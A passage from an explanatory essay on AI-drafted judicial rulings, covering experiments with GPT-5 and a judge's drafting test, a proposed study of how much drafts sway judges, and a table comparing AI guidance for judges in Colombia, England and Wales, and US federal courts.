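GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and newer models may behave differently. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The case concerned which state's law applied to a car accident, the same kind of question as in *Wilcox*. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges in an earlier experiment had done so only about half the time. This weakens the argument that language models can't apply legal rules reliably, but a result from one narrow question is no reason to trust a model with a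 disputed custody case.

In both experiments, the model and the judges worked separately, so neither shows what a judge does with an AI draft. According to Bloomberg Government, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas came closer with an experiment in his own office. He recorded how long he took to write a 130-page ruling in the traditional way. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from public documents in the case. He thinks the comparison shows that judges could work much faster with AI drafts if somebody checks the facts.

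Faster rulings are a serious point in favour of assistance, because delays harm people too. A man who waits an extra month in jail for a ruling may care little about who wrote the first draft. Judges have also long relied on clerks to summarise files and draft opinions. But a clerk can explain why she left a hospital's letter out of a summary, and a judge gradually learns which tasks she can trust each clerk to do.

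Rodriguez was also unusually well prepared to check the draft. He had already been through the evidence and written 130 pages about it, so he could hardly miss a gap. A judge who wants to save time would start from the draft instead. Rodriguez's experiment is therefore good evidence of how quickly a model can write, but much weaker evidence of how well a judge can check a draft in a case she doesn't yet know.

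A court could use written cases to measure how much a draft influences judges' decisions. Suppose 100 judges get the same file on an eviction. Fifty of them also get a draft in favour of the tenant, and the other fifty get an equally good draft in favour of the landlord. If 35 judges in the first group (70 per cent) and 20 in the second (40 per cent) decide for the tenant, the gap of 30 percentage points is the effect of the drafts, since the file was the same. The court could then ask other judges for a preliminary decision before giving them the same drafts, and see whether the gap shrinks. This method doesn't require establishing which party should have won.

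Governments are supporting AI in courts without waiting for such tests. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports, for example, that the German federal government is contributing money and technical help to AI projects in the states' courts.

### What official guidance asks of judges

England and Wales, like Colombia, have AI guidance for judges, which the judiciary first published as *Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* in December 2023 and has since revised. The Administrative Office of the US Courts sent interim guidance to the federal courts at the end of July 2025, just after the two judges had withdrawn their rulings. The table compares this guidance with the minimum rules in the Colombian judgment.

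| | Colombia | England and Wales | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model may do | Administration, correcting and summarising texts | Summarising; not recommended for legal research or analysis | Individual courts set their own rules, with a warning against delegating core judicial functions |
| Who verifies its output | The person who uses the tool | The judge, before relying on it | The person who uses the tool |
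| Disclosure | The decision must show where and how the judge used it | Judges generally need not describe preparatory work | Users should consider whether to disclose |
| Who answers for the result | An identifiable human | The judge, for anything produced in her name | The user, for all work done with AI |

All three sets of rules require a human to check the output and answer for it. They differ most on disclosure. In Colombia, a litigant who learns that a model summarised the evidence can ask to see the summary, while an English litigant may never find out that a model was used. The English approach treats a model like any other preparatory aid, such as a textbook, which judges don't list either. But a model that summarises evidence, unlike a textbook, selects which parts of the litigant's own evidence the judge will read.

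Making the user responsible for checking may also not be enough when someone else signs the decision. If the intern in the CorMedix case had checked the quotations badly and told nobody he had used ChatGPT, Neals would not have known that the draft needed a different kind of check. To address this, the English guidance recommends that judges discuss the use of AI with their staff. A judge could go further and require staff to mark any passage that began as a model's output.

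A more basic limitation is that a judge who checks a draft starts from what it contains. She can verify every quotation and still not know about material the draft omits, such as page 143. Turbék, in a policy paper for a German foundation, recommends a stricter standard, that the reasons for every decision must be the judge's own intellectual product. The standard is attractive but hard to enforce, since a judge who adopts a draft can always say that she agrees with it. Her claim would be more believable if she had written a preliminary decision before opening the draft, as Green recommends. If the draft then changed her mind, she could point to the argument that persuaded her.
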